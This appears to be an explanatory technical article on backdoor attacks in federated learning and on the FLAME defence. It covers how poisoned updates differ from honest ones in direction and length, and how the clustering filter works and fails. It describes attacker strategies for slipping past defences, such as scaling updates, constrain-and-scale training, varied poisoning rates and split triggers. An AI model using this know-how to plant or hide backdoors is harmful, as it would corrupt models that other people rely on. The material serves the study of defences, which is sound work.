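# Backdoored updates in federated learning: how direction, size and stealth arise, and how filtering, clipping and noising use them

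## How federated training works and how a backdoored update is measured

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the result to a central server, which merges the copies. The records never leave the client. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had mobile phones in mind, because the text and photos on a phone are useful for training language and image models but often too private or too large to upload to a data centre. Later applications include medical imaging and detecting intrusions in networks of connected devices.

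Because the server never sees the training data, it cannot directly tell whether a client trained honestly. A malicious client can therefore plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model give an output of the attacker's choosing on certain inputs while it works normally on all others. A neural network is a list of numbers, so a client's contribution has a direction and a length, and a backdoor may show in either. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, bases its defence on this observation. The defence leaves out contributions that point the wrong way, shortens those that are too long, and adds random noise to deal with whatever is left.

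### One round of federated averaging

The numbers in question are the network's parameters, often millions of them. Written out in a fixed order they form one long vector, and the whole model becomes a single point in a space with as many dimensions as there are parameters. Let Gₜ₋₁ stand for the global model, the shared model as it is when round t begins. The round then has four steps:

1. The server sends Gₜ₋₁ to n clients, usually a random selection from a larger pool.
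2. Each client i trains the model on its own data, for one or more passes, and arrives at a local model Wᵢ.
3. Each client sends Wᵢ back.
4. The server averages the local models into the next global model.

The last step, known as federated averaging or FedAvg, is this formula:

Gₜ = (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ) / n

It is often handier to work with what each client changed. The client update is the difference between the model a client returns and the global model it received, uᵢ = Wᵢ − Gₜ₋₁, and in terms of updates the same step reads:

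Gₜ = Gₜ₋₁ + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

For averaging, the two versions always give the same answer. (For measuring angles they do not, and that causes trouble further on.)

FedAvg in its general form gives clients with more data a larger weight. Most work on backdoors weights all clients equally instead, because the server cannot check how much data a client has and a malicious client could gain influence by overstating it. Nguyen and colleagues do so for this reason, as does *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that runs many attacks and defences under common settings. Some systems also multiply the average update by a server learning rate before adding it. In *BackFed*'s experiments, a low rate of 0.1 made a backdoor take hold more slowly but last longer once the attack had stopped, because it also shrank the honest updates that would have gradually removed the backdoor.

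For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, they simulated 100 clients and trained for 2,000 rounds before any attack began. The server picked 10 clients per round. For a next-word prediction task built from Reddit comments, they used 83,293 clients, one per comment author, with 100 taking part in each round.

In federated learning, data normally differ from client to client. Researchers call client data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) when different clients draw their data from different distributions. McMahan and colleagues already treated this as a defining feature of the setting. Some datasets are non-IID by nature, such as FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters that experimenters divide up by writer. With other datasets, experimenters create the unevenness artificially, usually by drawing the share of each class that a client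 receives from a Dirichlet distribution. The lower the distribution's parameter α, the more a client's data concentrates on a few classes. Dao and colleagues use α = 0.5 and list earlier papers that used 0.2 or 0.9. These differences in α are one reason why results from different papers are hard to compare.

Non-IID data makes honest updates differ from one another. A client whose photos are mostly of cats will pull the model in a different direction from a client whose photos are mostly of trucks, though both are honest. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Backdoor Resilience* (Yordanov, 2025), a thesis that reimplements FLAME with cryptographic protection, describes the server's problem as telling unusual but honest behaviour from malicious behaviour. Every measurement of a suspect update compares it with honest ones, so the spread among honest updates limits what the measurement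 can reveal.

### What a backdoor does, and how researchers score it

A backdoor needs a trigger, the feature of an input that sets it off. It may be a small patch of pixels that the attacker pastes into an image, or something that occurs naturally. In one well-known example the attacker wants images of green cars classified as frogs, and no one has to alter the images at all. Nguyen and colleagues state the attacker's aim in two lines. If f(G, x) is the output of the clean model G on input x, the poisoned model G′ should satisfy:

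f(G′, x) = c′ for every x in the trigger set, where c′ is the wrong output the attacker wants

f(G′, x) = f(G, x) for every other x

The second line distinguishes a backdoor from plain sabotage, which makes a model worse at everything, so the first test reveals it. A backdoored model passes any test that doesn't contain the trigger.

To reach this aim the attacker trains on two kinds of example at once. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, a survey of the field, write the objective as a sum of two losses, a loss being the number that training tries to make small:

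minimise Σ L(x, y) + Σ L(φ(x), τ(y))

The first sum runs over ordinary examples x with their correct labels y. The second runs over poisoned examples, where φ inserts the trigger and τ replaces the correct label with the attacker's. When a natural feature such as the green paint serves as the trigger, φ leaves the input unchanged. The balance between the two sums depends largely on the poisoned data rate, the share of a malicious client's training data that carries the backdoor. If a client has 500 training images and 125 carry the trigger and the false label, the rate is 25%.

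Two numbers measure the outcome of an attack. The attack success rate (called backdoor accuracy in FLAME) is the share of trigger inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. An attacker wants both to be high. A defender wants the success rate near zero and the accuracy close to what it would have been without a defence. The success rate alone is not enough to judge a defence, because a server that rejected every update would block the attack but also stop the model from learning.

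Studies apply these definitions differently, which changes the numbers they report. Dao and colleagues average the success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack. They also report the highest rate in any round and the backdoor's lifespan, which is the number of rounds the rate stays above 50% after the attack ends. They measure how much a defence lowers main-task accuracy in runs without any attacker. Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026), in *BackDFL*, study a decentralised variant in which clients exchange models directly with their neighbours. This variant has no single global model to test, so they report the success rate on the worst-affected honest client.

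The success rate can also be high when nobody has poisoned the model. In some newer attacks, the attacker computes a trigger pattern to suit the current global model. With one such attack, IBA, Dao and colleagues saw success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had begun to poison any local model, because the unpoisoned model already misclassified images with the trigger as the target class. Inspecting updates could not have prevented this part of the success rate, since there were no malicious updates yet.

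### What the attacker controls and what the server sees

The usual threat model, the set of assumptions about what an attacker can do, gives the attacker complete control over some of the clients. That control covers three things:

- **The data.** The attacker can relabel examples or add triggers to them, which researchers call data poisoning. Nguyen and colleagues give the case of traffic signs, where pictures of a 30 km/h limit receive the label 80 km/h.
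- **The local training.** The attacker can choose the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the loss function itself. An extra term in the loss can, for instance, penalise any departure from what an honest model would look like.
- **The submitted numbers.** Nothing forces a client to send the model that its training produced. It can multiply its update by a constant, or make up the vector outright.

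Researchers classify the last two as model poisoning. An attacker has a reason to multiply the update because averaging dilutes it. With ten clients, a single update moves the global model by only a tenth of the update's length.

The attacker does not control the server, the averaging or the honest clients. In Dao and colleagues' main experiments, it also does not choose when to take part. It compromises 10 of the 100 CIFAR-10 clients, and each round uses 10 clients picked at random. A round therefore includes one malicious client on average, but about one round in three includes none.

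The threat models also differ in how many clients the attacker controls and what it knows about the defence. Nguyen and colleagues allow the attacker any number of clients short of half, while Dao and colleagues set the share at 10% and Bouchiha and colleagues at 15% by default. FLAME depends on the limit of one half because it treats the majority as its standard of honest behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the server's defence in full, while Dao and colleagues assume that it does not. The first assumption is more cautious, and a defence that works only under the second may depend on the attacker's ignorance.

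Dao and colleagues assume that the server is trustworthy, that it can read every update, and that it has no clean data of its own to test models on. The lack of clean data follows from the purpose of federated learning, and it explains why so many defences rely on the geometry of the updates, which are all the server can examine. The assumption that the server can read every update does not always hold, because an update can leak information about the data behind it and many systems are designed to hide it. *Secure Aggregation Protocols*, a page in the documentation of the federated learning framework Flower, describes the standard remedy, in which clients encrypt their updates so that the server can decrypt only the sum u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.

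Averaging needs only the sum, so training proceeds as before. But the sum is of little use to a defender, who can't recover from it the length of each update or the angles between them. Yordanov points out that such protocols do not support clustering for this reason. RoFL partly works around the problem by making each client prove cryptographically that its hidden update is no longer than a set bound, which restores a check on length but not on direction. A more computationally demanding solution is secure multi-party computation, in which several machines jointly calculate on data that none of them can read. Nguyen and colleagues designed a version of FLAME that uses it. When Yordanov built such a version, comparing directions between all pairs of clients accounted for most of the overhead, and clipping and noising added little by comparison.

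### Length, direction and FLAME's three types

Where the server can read the updates, it has two basic measurements. The magnitude of an update is its length in the ordinary geometric sense, the L2 norm:

‖u‖ = √(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₚ²)

Here the subscripts run over the p parameters of a single update. The direction of an update means something only in comparison with another, and the usual comparison is the cosine distance:

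d(uᵢ, uⱼ) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, so the distance is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Because the formula divides by the updates' lengths, multiplying an update by 20 does not change its cosine distance from any other update. Angular deviation is the angle between an update and the benign ones, measured by cosine distance.

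Nguyen and colleagues sort backdoored updates into three types by direction and magnitude. The first type has an ordinary magnitude but a large angular deviation, which they attribute to a high poisoned data rate or many passes of local training, both of which fit the model closely to the backdoor. The second has a small angular deviation but a very large magnitude, because the attacker has scaled the update up to outweigh the honest clients. The third is stealthy: its direction and magnitude both lie within the range of benign updates, because the attacker constrained the training or scaled the result down. FLAME uses filtering against the first type, clipping against the second and noising against the third. These types describe what attackers have tended to do, and a single update can have both a large angular deviation and a large magnitude. The attacker chooses the poisoned data rate,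 the number of passes and the scaling factor, and Nguyen and colleagues say it can fully control both angular deviation and magnitude. An attacker who knows the defence may therefore choose differently.

### Two different angles

In FLAME, Nguyen and colleagues describe measuring the angle between updates, and they recommend cosine distance because an attacker who scales an update up does not change its angle. However, their formula and pseudocode use the vectors Wᵢ and Wⱼ, which stand for whole local models in the same paper. The clipping step does work with updates, since it subtracts the global model first.

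Each local model is the shared global model plus that client's update, Wᵢ = G + uᵢ. The update is normally short compared with G, so any two local models point in almost the same direction, even when their updates point in very different directions.

If a global model has length 10, and two updates of length 0.5 are at right angles to it and to each other, the cosine distance between the updates is 1. Adding each update to the global model gives two models with a dot product of 10² = 100 and a squared length of 10² + 0.5² = 100.25 each. The cosine distance between these models is 1 − 100/100.25, or about 0.0025, which corresponds to an angle of about 4 degrees.

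If one client multiplies its update by 20, to a length of 10, the update's direction does not change, and its cosine distance from the other update is still 1. But the client's whole model is now the sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length, the global model and the scaled update, so its angle from the global model increases from less than 3 degrees to 45 degrees.

A few more pairs, all with updates at right angles to the same global model, show how far the two measurements can disagree:

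| Pair of updates | Cosine distance between updates | Cosine distance between whole models |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths 0.5 and 0.5, right angle | 1 | 0.0025 |
| Lengths 0.5 and 0.5, opposite directions | 2 | 0.005 |
| Lengths 0.5 and 10, same direction | 0 | 0.26 |
| Lengths 0.5 and 10, right angle | 1 | 0.29 |

Judged by their updates, the two clients that pull in opposite directions are as far apart as clients can be, and the two that pull the same way are identical. Judged by their whole models, the clients that pull the same way are about fifty times further apart than the ones that pull in opposite directions. The reason is that for short updates the whole-model distance comes to approximately

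‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² / (2‖G‖²)

where vᵢ is the part of update uᵢ that is perpendicular to the global model. This is the squared straight-line distance between the two updates, leaving out any part that lies along G, divided by a constant. It mixes length with direction.

The argument that scaling does not affect the measurement therefore holds for updates but not for the formula as printed, unless the attacker scales the whole model, including the global part. The printed version need not be a worse defence, because comparing whole models can catch a scaled-up update that a comparison of directions alone would miss. The small distances are not a problem in themselves either, because FLAME's clustering algorithm determines from the data what counts as close. However, the printed version's result depends on the length of the update. An attacker who shrinks an update brings the whole model closer to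 the global one, whichever way the update points. Nguyen and colleagues found on three datasets that benign updates also get shorter in later rounds. If the global model keeps its length, whole-model distances then fall with the square of the update length.

Public implementations do not settle whether FLAME compares whole models or updates. encryptogroup's *SAFEFL*, a framework that includes FLAME among its aggregation rules, runs every rule on the clients' local gradients, which serve as updates, and adapts any rule that originally worked on whole models. According to its documentation, using updates is equivalent to using whole models as long as the global model is known. This is true for averages, medians and straight-line distances, because adding the same vector to every point shifts them all equally, but not for cosine distance, which depends on where the origin lies. In the documentation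 for *FLAME*, an unofficial implementation of the defence, the GitHub user zhmzm does not specify which vectors the code compares. Dao and colleagues write that FLAME filters "in the parameter space", which suggests whole models, but they use the same phrase elsewhere for the directions of updates.

Two experiments on FLAME may therefore have tested different filters, one that responds only to an update's direction and one that responds to both its direction and its length. The angle between updates is the relevant one for explaining why a backdoor would change the direction of a client's contribution, because an update contains only what the client's own training changed.

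## Why learning a backdoor turns an update away from benign ones

A malicious client trains on the backdoor as well as the main task, which is all an honest client trains on, so its update is a compromise between the two tasks. Calculating a single training step is enough to show how far this update points away from an honest one.

### Two gradients in one update

The gradient of a loss is the vector that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of that rise. Training moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. Because a client's loss is an average over its examples, its gradient is an average too. Let gₘ be the average gradient over the client's correctly labelled examples, g_b the average over its poisoned ones, and ρ the poisoned data rate. The malicious client's gradient is then

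g = (1 − ρ) gₘ + ρ g_b

After one step with learning rate η its update is −ηg, whereas an honest client with the same clean data would send −ηgₘ. Suppose that g_b is k times as long as gₘ and at right angles to it. The malicious gradient then has a part of length (1 − ρ)‖gₘ‖ along the honest direction and a part of length ρk‖gₘ‖ across it. The learning rate cancels, and the angular deviation φ satisfies

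tan φ = ρk / (1 − ρ)

If a fifth of the data is poisoned, φ is 14 degrees when the two gradients are equally long and 68 degrees when the backdoor gradient is ten times as long. The corresponding cosine distances are 0.03 and 0.63.

| Poisoned data rate | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3° | 9° | 28° |
| 20% | 14° | 37° | 68° |
| 50% | 45° | 72° | 84° |

A larger length ratio k can make up for a lower poisoned data rate, and vice versa. Poisoning 1% of the data when k is 100 turns the update by about 45 degrees, the same as poisoning half of it when k is 1. So a low poisoned data rate doesn't guarantee a small angle.

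### Why k grows, and why it falls again

After many rounds the global model gets most ordinary examples right, so they produce little gradient. The poisoned examples still carry labels that contradict the model's output. Bilgin (2021), in *Anomaly Localization in Model Gradients Under Backdoor Attacks Against Federated Learning*, works this out for the last layer of a network. With a squared-error loss and a single output, the gradient of the output bias (a constant that the network adds before computing its output) is

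(ŷ − y) g′(a)

where ŷ is the network's output, y the label and g′(a) the slope of the output function. A false label makes the first factor large. The ordinary weights of that layer have a third factor, the signal from the layer before, so the effect shows most clearly in the biases.

Most classifiers use a different loss, cross-entropy, for which the bias gradient is the predicted probability minus the label. If the model gives a picture of a car a probability of 0.99 for "car", the error on that output is −0.01 with the correct label, while the false label "bird" produces errors of 0.99 on "car" and nearly −1 on "bird". The false label therefore makes the gradient in the output biases roughly a hundred times as long here.

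Averaging gradients over many examples widens the gap between backdoored and benign updates. Near the optimum of the main task, the gradients of different honest examples largely cancel, while those of poisoned examples add up because they share a trigger and a target label. *Angel or Demon* (2026), a study of backdoors in deep reinforcement learning (where a network learns from rewards), assumes in its theory that the gradients of all poisoned examples lie close to one "backdoor direction".

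Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, measured the length ratio and the cosine between poisoned and clean gradients, though in ordinary centralised training. In one experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of clothing, they added a white square and the label "coat" to a number of images equal to 1% of the training set. They then retrained a network that had already learned the clean data for 20 passes. In the early passes, the poisoned gradients were much longer than the clean ones.

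In two other experiments they mislabelled blended images of coats and dresses. The ratio was larger when they retrained a finished model than when they trained one from scratch, which they attributed to the clean gradients having shrunk. But one run used a linear model and the other a small neural network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of convergence. Nguyen and colleagues also saw benign updates get shorter in later rounds, which is consistent with the shrinking-gradient explanation.

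However, k falls as the network learns the backdoor, because the false labels stop contradicting the network's output. In the white-square experiment, the difference in length had faded by the end of retraining. The same should happen across rounds in federated learning, because the server sends the partly backdoored model back to the attacker. Bilgin saw a similar effect with ten clients training on CIFAR-10. One client labelled striped cars as birds, and these made up a third of its data. In the first rounds, its largest change to an output bias stood out clearly from the other clients' largest changes. The gap then shrank until the seventh round, after which the malicious client looked normal.

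That experiment tracked the size of changes in one layer, and an angle may behave differently. Its result still fits the two-gradient model's prediction that a backdoor turns an update most when the attacker first introduces it into a well-trained model, and less as the model learns it.

### More local training

The formula describes a single step, but a client usually takes many before it sends its update. Suppose the main task's optimum lies at distance a from the global model along one axis, and the backdoor's lies at distance b along a perpendicular axis. If both losses curve equally, k = b/a at the start. When ρ is below one half, the client approaches the main-task optimum faster because that task has more weight in the loss. The main-task part of the update then stops growing while the backdoor part keeps growing, so the tangent of the deviation rises from ρk/(1 − ρ) towards k.

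At a poisoned data rate of 20%, further training increases the angle from 14 to 45 degrees for k = 1 and from 68 to 84 degrees for k = 10. With enough training, the rate no longer affects the angle, because the client reaches both optima however it weights them. Above a rate of 50%, further training reduces the angle instead. The calculation assumes that the two tasks do not interfere. *Angel or Demon* makes a closely related assumption about the curvature of the loss and describes it as a simplification.

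Attackers have a reason to accept the larger angle, because more malicious training can make the backdoor succeed more often. In preliminary experiments on CIFAR-10 for *SoK*, a review of distributed backdoor attacks, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) found that the attack success rate rose from 72.7% with two local passes of malicious training to 81.5% with four and 83.8% with six.

Two clients with the same ρ and the same number of passes can send quite different updates, because the order of the training examples also matters. A fixed mixture of two gradients doesn't capture this effect. Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, compared attackers who spread their poisoned examples evenly over the local batches with attackers who put the same number in only the first, middle or last batches. Poisoning late made the attack much more effective, likely because main-task steps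 taken after the poisoned ones partly undo them.

### When the gradients are not at right angles

If the angle between the two gradients is θ, the formula becomes

tan φ = ρk sin θ / (1 − ρ + ρk cos θ)

For very large k, the deviation approaches θ. At a poisoned data rate of 20%, gradients at right angles give a deviation of 14 degrees for k = 1 and 68 degrees for k = 10. If the gradients partly agree, with θ at 60 degrees, the deviations are 11 and 44 degrees. If they partly conflict, with θ at 120 degrees, the deviations are 14 and 97 degrees, and the update for k = 10 points slightly backwards on the main task.

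Poisoned and clean gradients partly agree when fitting the poisoned examples also helps the main task, for instance if some of the images with the trigger already belong to the target class. They conflict when the attacker relabels something that the model already recognises by features it needs for other inputs. In the blended-image experiments of Hong and colleagues, a picture that was mostly coat was labelled "dress". The cosine between poisoned and clean gradients was negative, and in the retraining run it moved towards −1 as the coat became more dominant. Relabelling green cars as frogs plausibly causes a milder conflict, because a green car shares most of its features with other cars.

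A right angle is a better guess for a pasted pattern. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work that identifies right angles between the backdoor and main-task gradients as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks. In the white-square experiment, the square was a new feature that the network could learn without disturbing the old ones much, and the cosine was close to zero by the end of retraining. But the poisoned gradients had already become short by then, so this result is weaker support for assuming a right angle at the start, when k is high and the angle matters most.

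### When honest updates already point apart

So far the malicious update has had a single honest direction to deviate from. With non-IID data there are many. Let β be the typical angle between two honest updates, and assume that the backdoor gradient is at right angles to all of them. Then the angle ψ between a malicious update and an honest one from another client satisfies

cos ψ = cos β · cos φ

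If honest updates are 60 degrees apart, a backdoor that turns its own client's update by 14 degrees leaves it 61 degrees from the others. The spread among honest clients hides nearly all of the deviation. Even the 68-degree deviation leaves the update only 79 degrees from the others, 19 degrees more than the angle between two honest updates.

Malicious clients, however, may move closer to each other. If they share a backdoor gradient, two clients that each deviate by 68 degrees are 21 degrees apart, compared with 60 for two honest clients. Under strongly non-IID data, malicious updates may therefore agree with each other more than honest ones do, which is a problem for any defence that treats agreement as a sign of honesty.

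Nguyen and colleagues varied the spread on CIFAR-10 by assigning each client one of the ten classes and raising the share of its images that came from that class. Their filter, which clusters clients by angle, detected the poisoned models when the data were fairly even but missed them when the data were very uneven. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, also warn that natural differences among benign updates easily disturb pairwise cosine measurements.

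Zawad and colleagues describe how an honest client with a narrow range of data overfits to it, so that its update comes to resemble that of an attacker who has overfitted to a trigger. However, in their experiments, where half the clients in each round were malicious and poisoned half of every batch, the median attack success rate fell and results varied more as the data became more uneven. They attribute this to strong local features drowning out the trigger. In the two-gradient model this would correspond to a lower k, because a global model fits a client with unusual data less well, which makes that client's main-task gradient longer.

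An attacker can also deliberately blur the boundary between malicious and benign updates by varying how much data each client poisons. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on network traffic from household devices, with 80 malicious clients out of 200, each poisoning a random share of its data between 5% and 20%. The formula gives these clients deviations of 28 to 68 degrees at k = 10 and 3 to 14 degrees at k = 1, spread continuously with no clear gap between them and the benign updates. The filter on its own correctly identified none of the malicious clients.

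### Where in the network the deviation sits

The angle between two updates with millions of parameters can be small even if a few of those parameters point in a very different direction. Suppose one layer accounts for 4% of an update's squared length, and the backdoor turns that layer by 90 degrees and leaves the rest unchanged. The cosine between the original and backdoored updates is then 0.96, which is an angle of about 16 degrees.

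Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, therefore measure each layer separately. For layer ℓ they average the cosine distance over all pairs of the N clients:

d_ℓ = 2 / (N(N − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} d(uᵢ^ℓ, uⱼ^ℓ)

Here uᵢ^ℓ is the part of client i's update for the layer. They report that poisoning causes disagreement in specific layers, and their defence compares clients only on the five layers with the highest scores. It picks these layers again each round, because where the disagreement appears depends on the attack and the state of the model. A high score alone doesn't prove an attack, since uneven data can also make honest clients disagree in a layer. In Bilgin's experiment with one malicious client, the abnormal changes were confined to the output biases, which are ten numbers in a ten-class network.

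*Secure Federated Learning against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering* (2023) tracks the cosine between the last layer of each update and the last layer of the global model, rather than between different clients' updates. In its experiments, 10 of 100 clients took part in each round. The cosine for benign updates tended to fall as training went on, and the proposed defence treats a value much higher than the other clients' as a sign of an attack.

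Xu and colleagues measure the cosine between each client's whole update and the whole global model. They report that malicious clients tend to have cosines similar to one another's and different from those of honest clients. Updates get shorter as training converges, but these cosines do not shrink with them, so direction stays informative for longer than length. They add that in a large model, the parameters that serve the main task can dominate the vector and hide a subtle malicious change in direction. These findings support the idea that backdoors affect an update's direction, but they do not verify the angles in the table above, because φ is not the angle to the global model.

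### The distributed backdoor attack

FLAME gives the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) as an example of an attack whose updates have a large angular deviation. DBA, which Chulin Xie and colleagues proposed in 2020, splits a trigger among several malicious clients. If the full trigger is four short bars in the corner of an image, each of four clients trains on images with only one of the bars, and the attacker later uses all four together. Xie and colleagues reported that DBA was more effective, longer-lasting and harder to detect than one attacker using the whole trigger.

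There is no obvious reason for splitting a trigger to increase the angle. Each client still runs an ordinary backdoor attack with a small trigger, and the attacker chooses the poisoned data rate and number of local passes independently of the split. In the original image experiments, the attackers poisoned 5 of every 64 training examples for CIFAR-10 and 20 of every 64 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. At these rates, the formula gives angles of 5 degrees for CIFAR-10 and 24 degrees for MNIST when k = 1, and 40 and 78 degrees when k = 10. One version of the attack also multiplied its updates by 100, so it belongs at least as much with the attacks that use oversized updates.

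Lian and colleagues argue that the original comparison was flawed because the distributed attack both split the trigger and used four attackers instead of one. They reviewed nineteen studies of distributed backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with the same attackers using the whole trigger. In November 2026 they published that comparison, with 875 paired training runs. The runs in each pair had the same clients with the same data, and the server picked them in the same order. The main experiments had 100 clients with non-IID data, and the server picked ten per round. The three basic set-ups were one attacker with the whole trigger, four attackers with the whole trigger, and four attackers with one piece each.

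Using several attackers instead of one, each with the whole trigger, raised the attack success rate in every repetition, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the configuration. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had the same opportunity to tune their training. In a reproduction of the original pattern, attackers sent scaled updates one after another. After a hundred clean rounds, the success rate was 8.5 points higher for four attackers with pieces of the trigger than for a single attacker who had attacked once, and 22.8 points higher for four attackers with the whole trigger. A single attacker who attacked four times came within 6.1 points of the four with the whole trigger.

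Splitting the trigger into bars did help in some cases, depending on where the bars were. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, after 100 clean rounds, the split trigger was 9.6 points behind the whole one when the bars were close together, as in the original attack, and 16.6 points ahead when the same bars were in the four corners of the image. The authors ran the corner tests after seeing the main results and call them exploratory.

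They also found that models trained on pieces of the trigger do not learn one combined trigger. In these models, the most effective single piece reached a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. This fits the view that each client plants its own small backdoor.

The most relevant results on the angle come from runs with a defence. These runs tested FLAME alongside Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to their neighbours, and FLTrust, which compares each update with one that the server computes from a small clean dataset. No attacker scaled its updates. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the attackers trained for six local passes, compared with two for honest clients, and started from a model that had already learned the main task. The two-gradient model predicts a large deviation under these conditions.

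| Defence | Success, whole trigger | Success, split trigger | Malicious updates accepted, whole | Malicious updates accepted, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 86.4% | all | all |
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% | 21.8% | 16.6% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% | 63.5% | 58.2% |

None of the three defences let through more of the split updates than of the whole-trigger ones, except that FLAME accepted slightly more on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (23.1% against 19.6% on MNIST). On those two datasets, all three defences still kept the success rate below 3% for both kinds of update. Nguyen and colleagues had reported that FLAME reduced DBA's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 3.2%. In the newer experiments, the reduction was also large, but the remaining success rate was higher.

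Acceptance rates are only indirect evidence about direction, and the experiments cover only small patches on images, with five repetitions per configuration. But the results match what we would expect from the two-gradient model, because splitting a trigger doesn't change the share of poisoned examples or their false labels, which are what turn the update.

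## How filtering by direction works and when it fails

Training on a backdoor tends to turn an update away from benign ones, and FLAME's filter removes the updates that have turned furthest. No update is known to be benign in advance, so the server compares the clients' updates with one another and accepts a majority that points in roughly the same direction.

### From distances to a cluster

The server first computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients' updates, which makes 21 distances for 7 clients and 4,950 for 100. (FLAME's printed formula compares whole models, but the filter is easier to follow with updates.) HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, then groups updates that lie close together and labels isolated ones as outliers. It determines the number of clusters and how close updates must be from the data, so neither has to be set in advance. Nguyen and colleagues also require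 a cluster to contain at least n/2 + 1 of the n clients.

Suppose that seven clients take part, so that the minimum is 4 after rounding down. Clients A to E are honest, though E has unusual data, and X and Y are malicious. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It builds a minimal spanning tree, the network of links that connects all the clients with the smallest total distance and no loops. Seven clients need six links. Let them be X–Y (0.05), A–B (0.10), B–C (0.12), C–D (0.15), D–E (0.30) and E–X (0.60).
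2. It goes through the links from the shortest to the longest and merges the groups at either end of each one.
3. It keeps every group with at least four members as a candidate.
4. It uses a score called stability to choose the final cluster, and labels everyone outside it an outlier.

| Distance | Group that forms | Size | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | X, Y | 2 | no |
| 0.10 | A, B | 2 | no |
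| 0.12 | A, B, C | 3 | no |
| 0.15 | A, B, C, D | 4 | yes |
| 0.30 | A, B, C, D, E | 5 | yes |
| 0.60 | all seven | 7 | yes |

Stability depends on density, which HDBSCAN defines as one divided by distance. For a cluster C it is

S(C) = Σ (1/dᵢ − 1/d_C)

where d_C is the distance at which C separates from a larger group and dᵢ is the distance at which member i drops out of C. (For the group of all clients, 1/d_C is zero.) To see who drops out when, read the table from the bottom up. X and Y leave at a density of 1.7 and E leaves at 3.3. A, B, C and D stay together until 6.7, where the group would fall below the minimum size.

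HDBSCAN ordinarily uses stability to choose between rival clusters, such as one large group and two smaller groups inside it. FLAME requires at least four clients per cluster, so seven clients cannot split into two clusters and there are no rivals to choose between. The hdbscan software library, whose method Nguyen and colleagues follow, then keeps the clients that stay clustered at the highest density. Here those are A, B, C and D, so the filter rejects X, Y and E.

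X and Y are the closest pair, but the filter still rejects them because a cluster needs at least four clients. It also rejects E, which is honest. The filter keeps the smallest group that reaches the minimum, so if clients join one at a time, it rejects almost half of them even when nobody is attacking.

### Why a fixed number of clusters fails

Auror, an earlier defence, used K-means, an algorithm that divides points into a number of clusters chosen in advance. It used two clusters and always rejected the smaller one, so it rejected honest clients even in rounds without attackers.

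An attacker can also exploit the fixed number of clusters. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack in which one group of clients plants a backdoor and another sends random models. The random models lie so far from all the others that K-means puts them in their own cluster and groups the backdoored models with the honest ones. Planting several backdoors at once has a similar effect. Two backdoors and the honest clients make three groups, so with only two clusters, two groups must share one. Those two need not include the honest group, but the attacker can make it likely that they do by moving the other groups far enough away.

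Without a large minimum group size, HDBSCAN would separate the groups, but the server would still have to decide which to trust. FLAME accepts only a group that meets its minimum size, which is four here. If X and Y carried different backdoors and pointed in different directions, the filter would reject both because neither would belong to a group of four.

### How often the filter is wrong

Nguyen and colleagues report two error measures for the filter on its own, under names that usually mean something else. Their "true positive rate" is

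TP / (TP + FP)

where TP counts the malicious models that the filter rejected and FP the honest ones that it rejected. This is the share of rejected models that were malicious, which most researchers call precision. Their "true negative rate" is the share of admitted models that were honest. In the seven-client example the first number would be 67% and the second 100%, although the filter caught every attacker.

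They tested the filter against constrain-and-scale, an attack that trains the backdoored model to look normal:

| Dataset | FLAME: malicious share of rejected | FLAME: honest share of admitted | Auror: malicious share of rejected | Auror: honest share of admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 22.2% | 100% | 0% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 86.2% | 0% | 90.0% |
| IoT traffic | 59.5% | 100% | 0% | 70.2% |

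On Reddit, FLAME admitted no malicious models, but about 78% of the models it rejected were honest. The counts can be estimated from the results for Krum, a defence that keeps one model and rejects the rest. On Reddit, the model Krum kept was malicious, as were 9.1% of those it rejected. This would fit a round of 100 clients with 10 attackers, nine of them among the 99 rejected. FLAME would then have rejected 45 models, 10 from the attackers and 35 from the 90 honest clients. The same reasoning for the IoT data suggests that FLAME rejected the models of all 25 attackers and 17 of the 75 honest clients.

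The filter did worst on CIFAR-10, where malicious models made up 23.8% of the models it rejected and 13.8% of those it admitted. That is not much better than rejecting clients at random. The comparison with Auror is uncertain on this dataset, because at most 10% of the clients were malicious going by Auror's figures, and at least 13.8% going by FLAME's.

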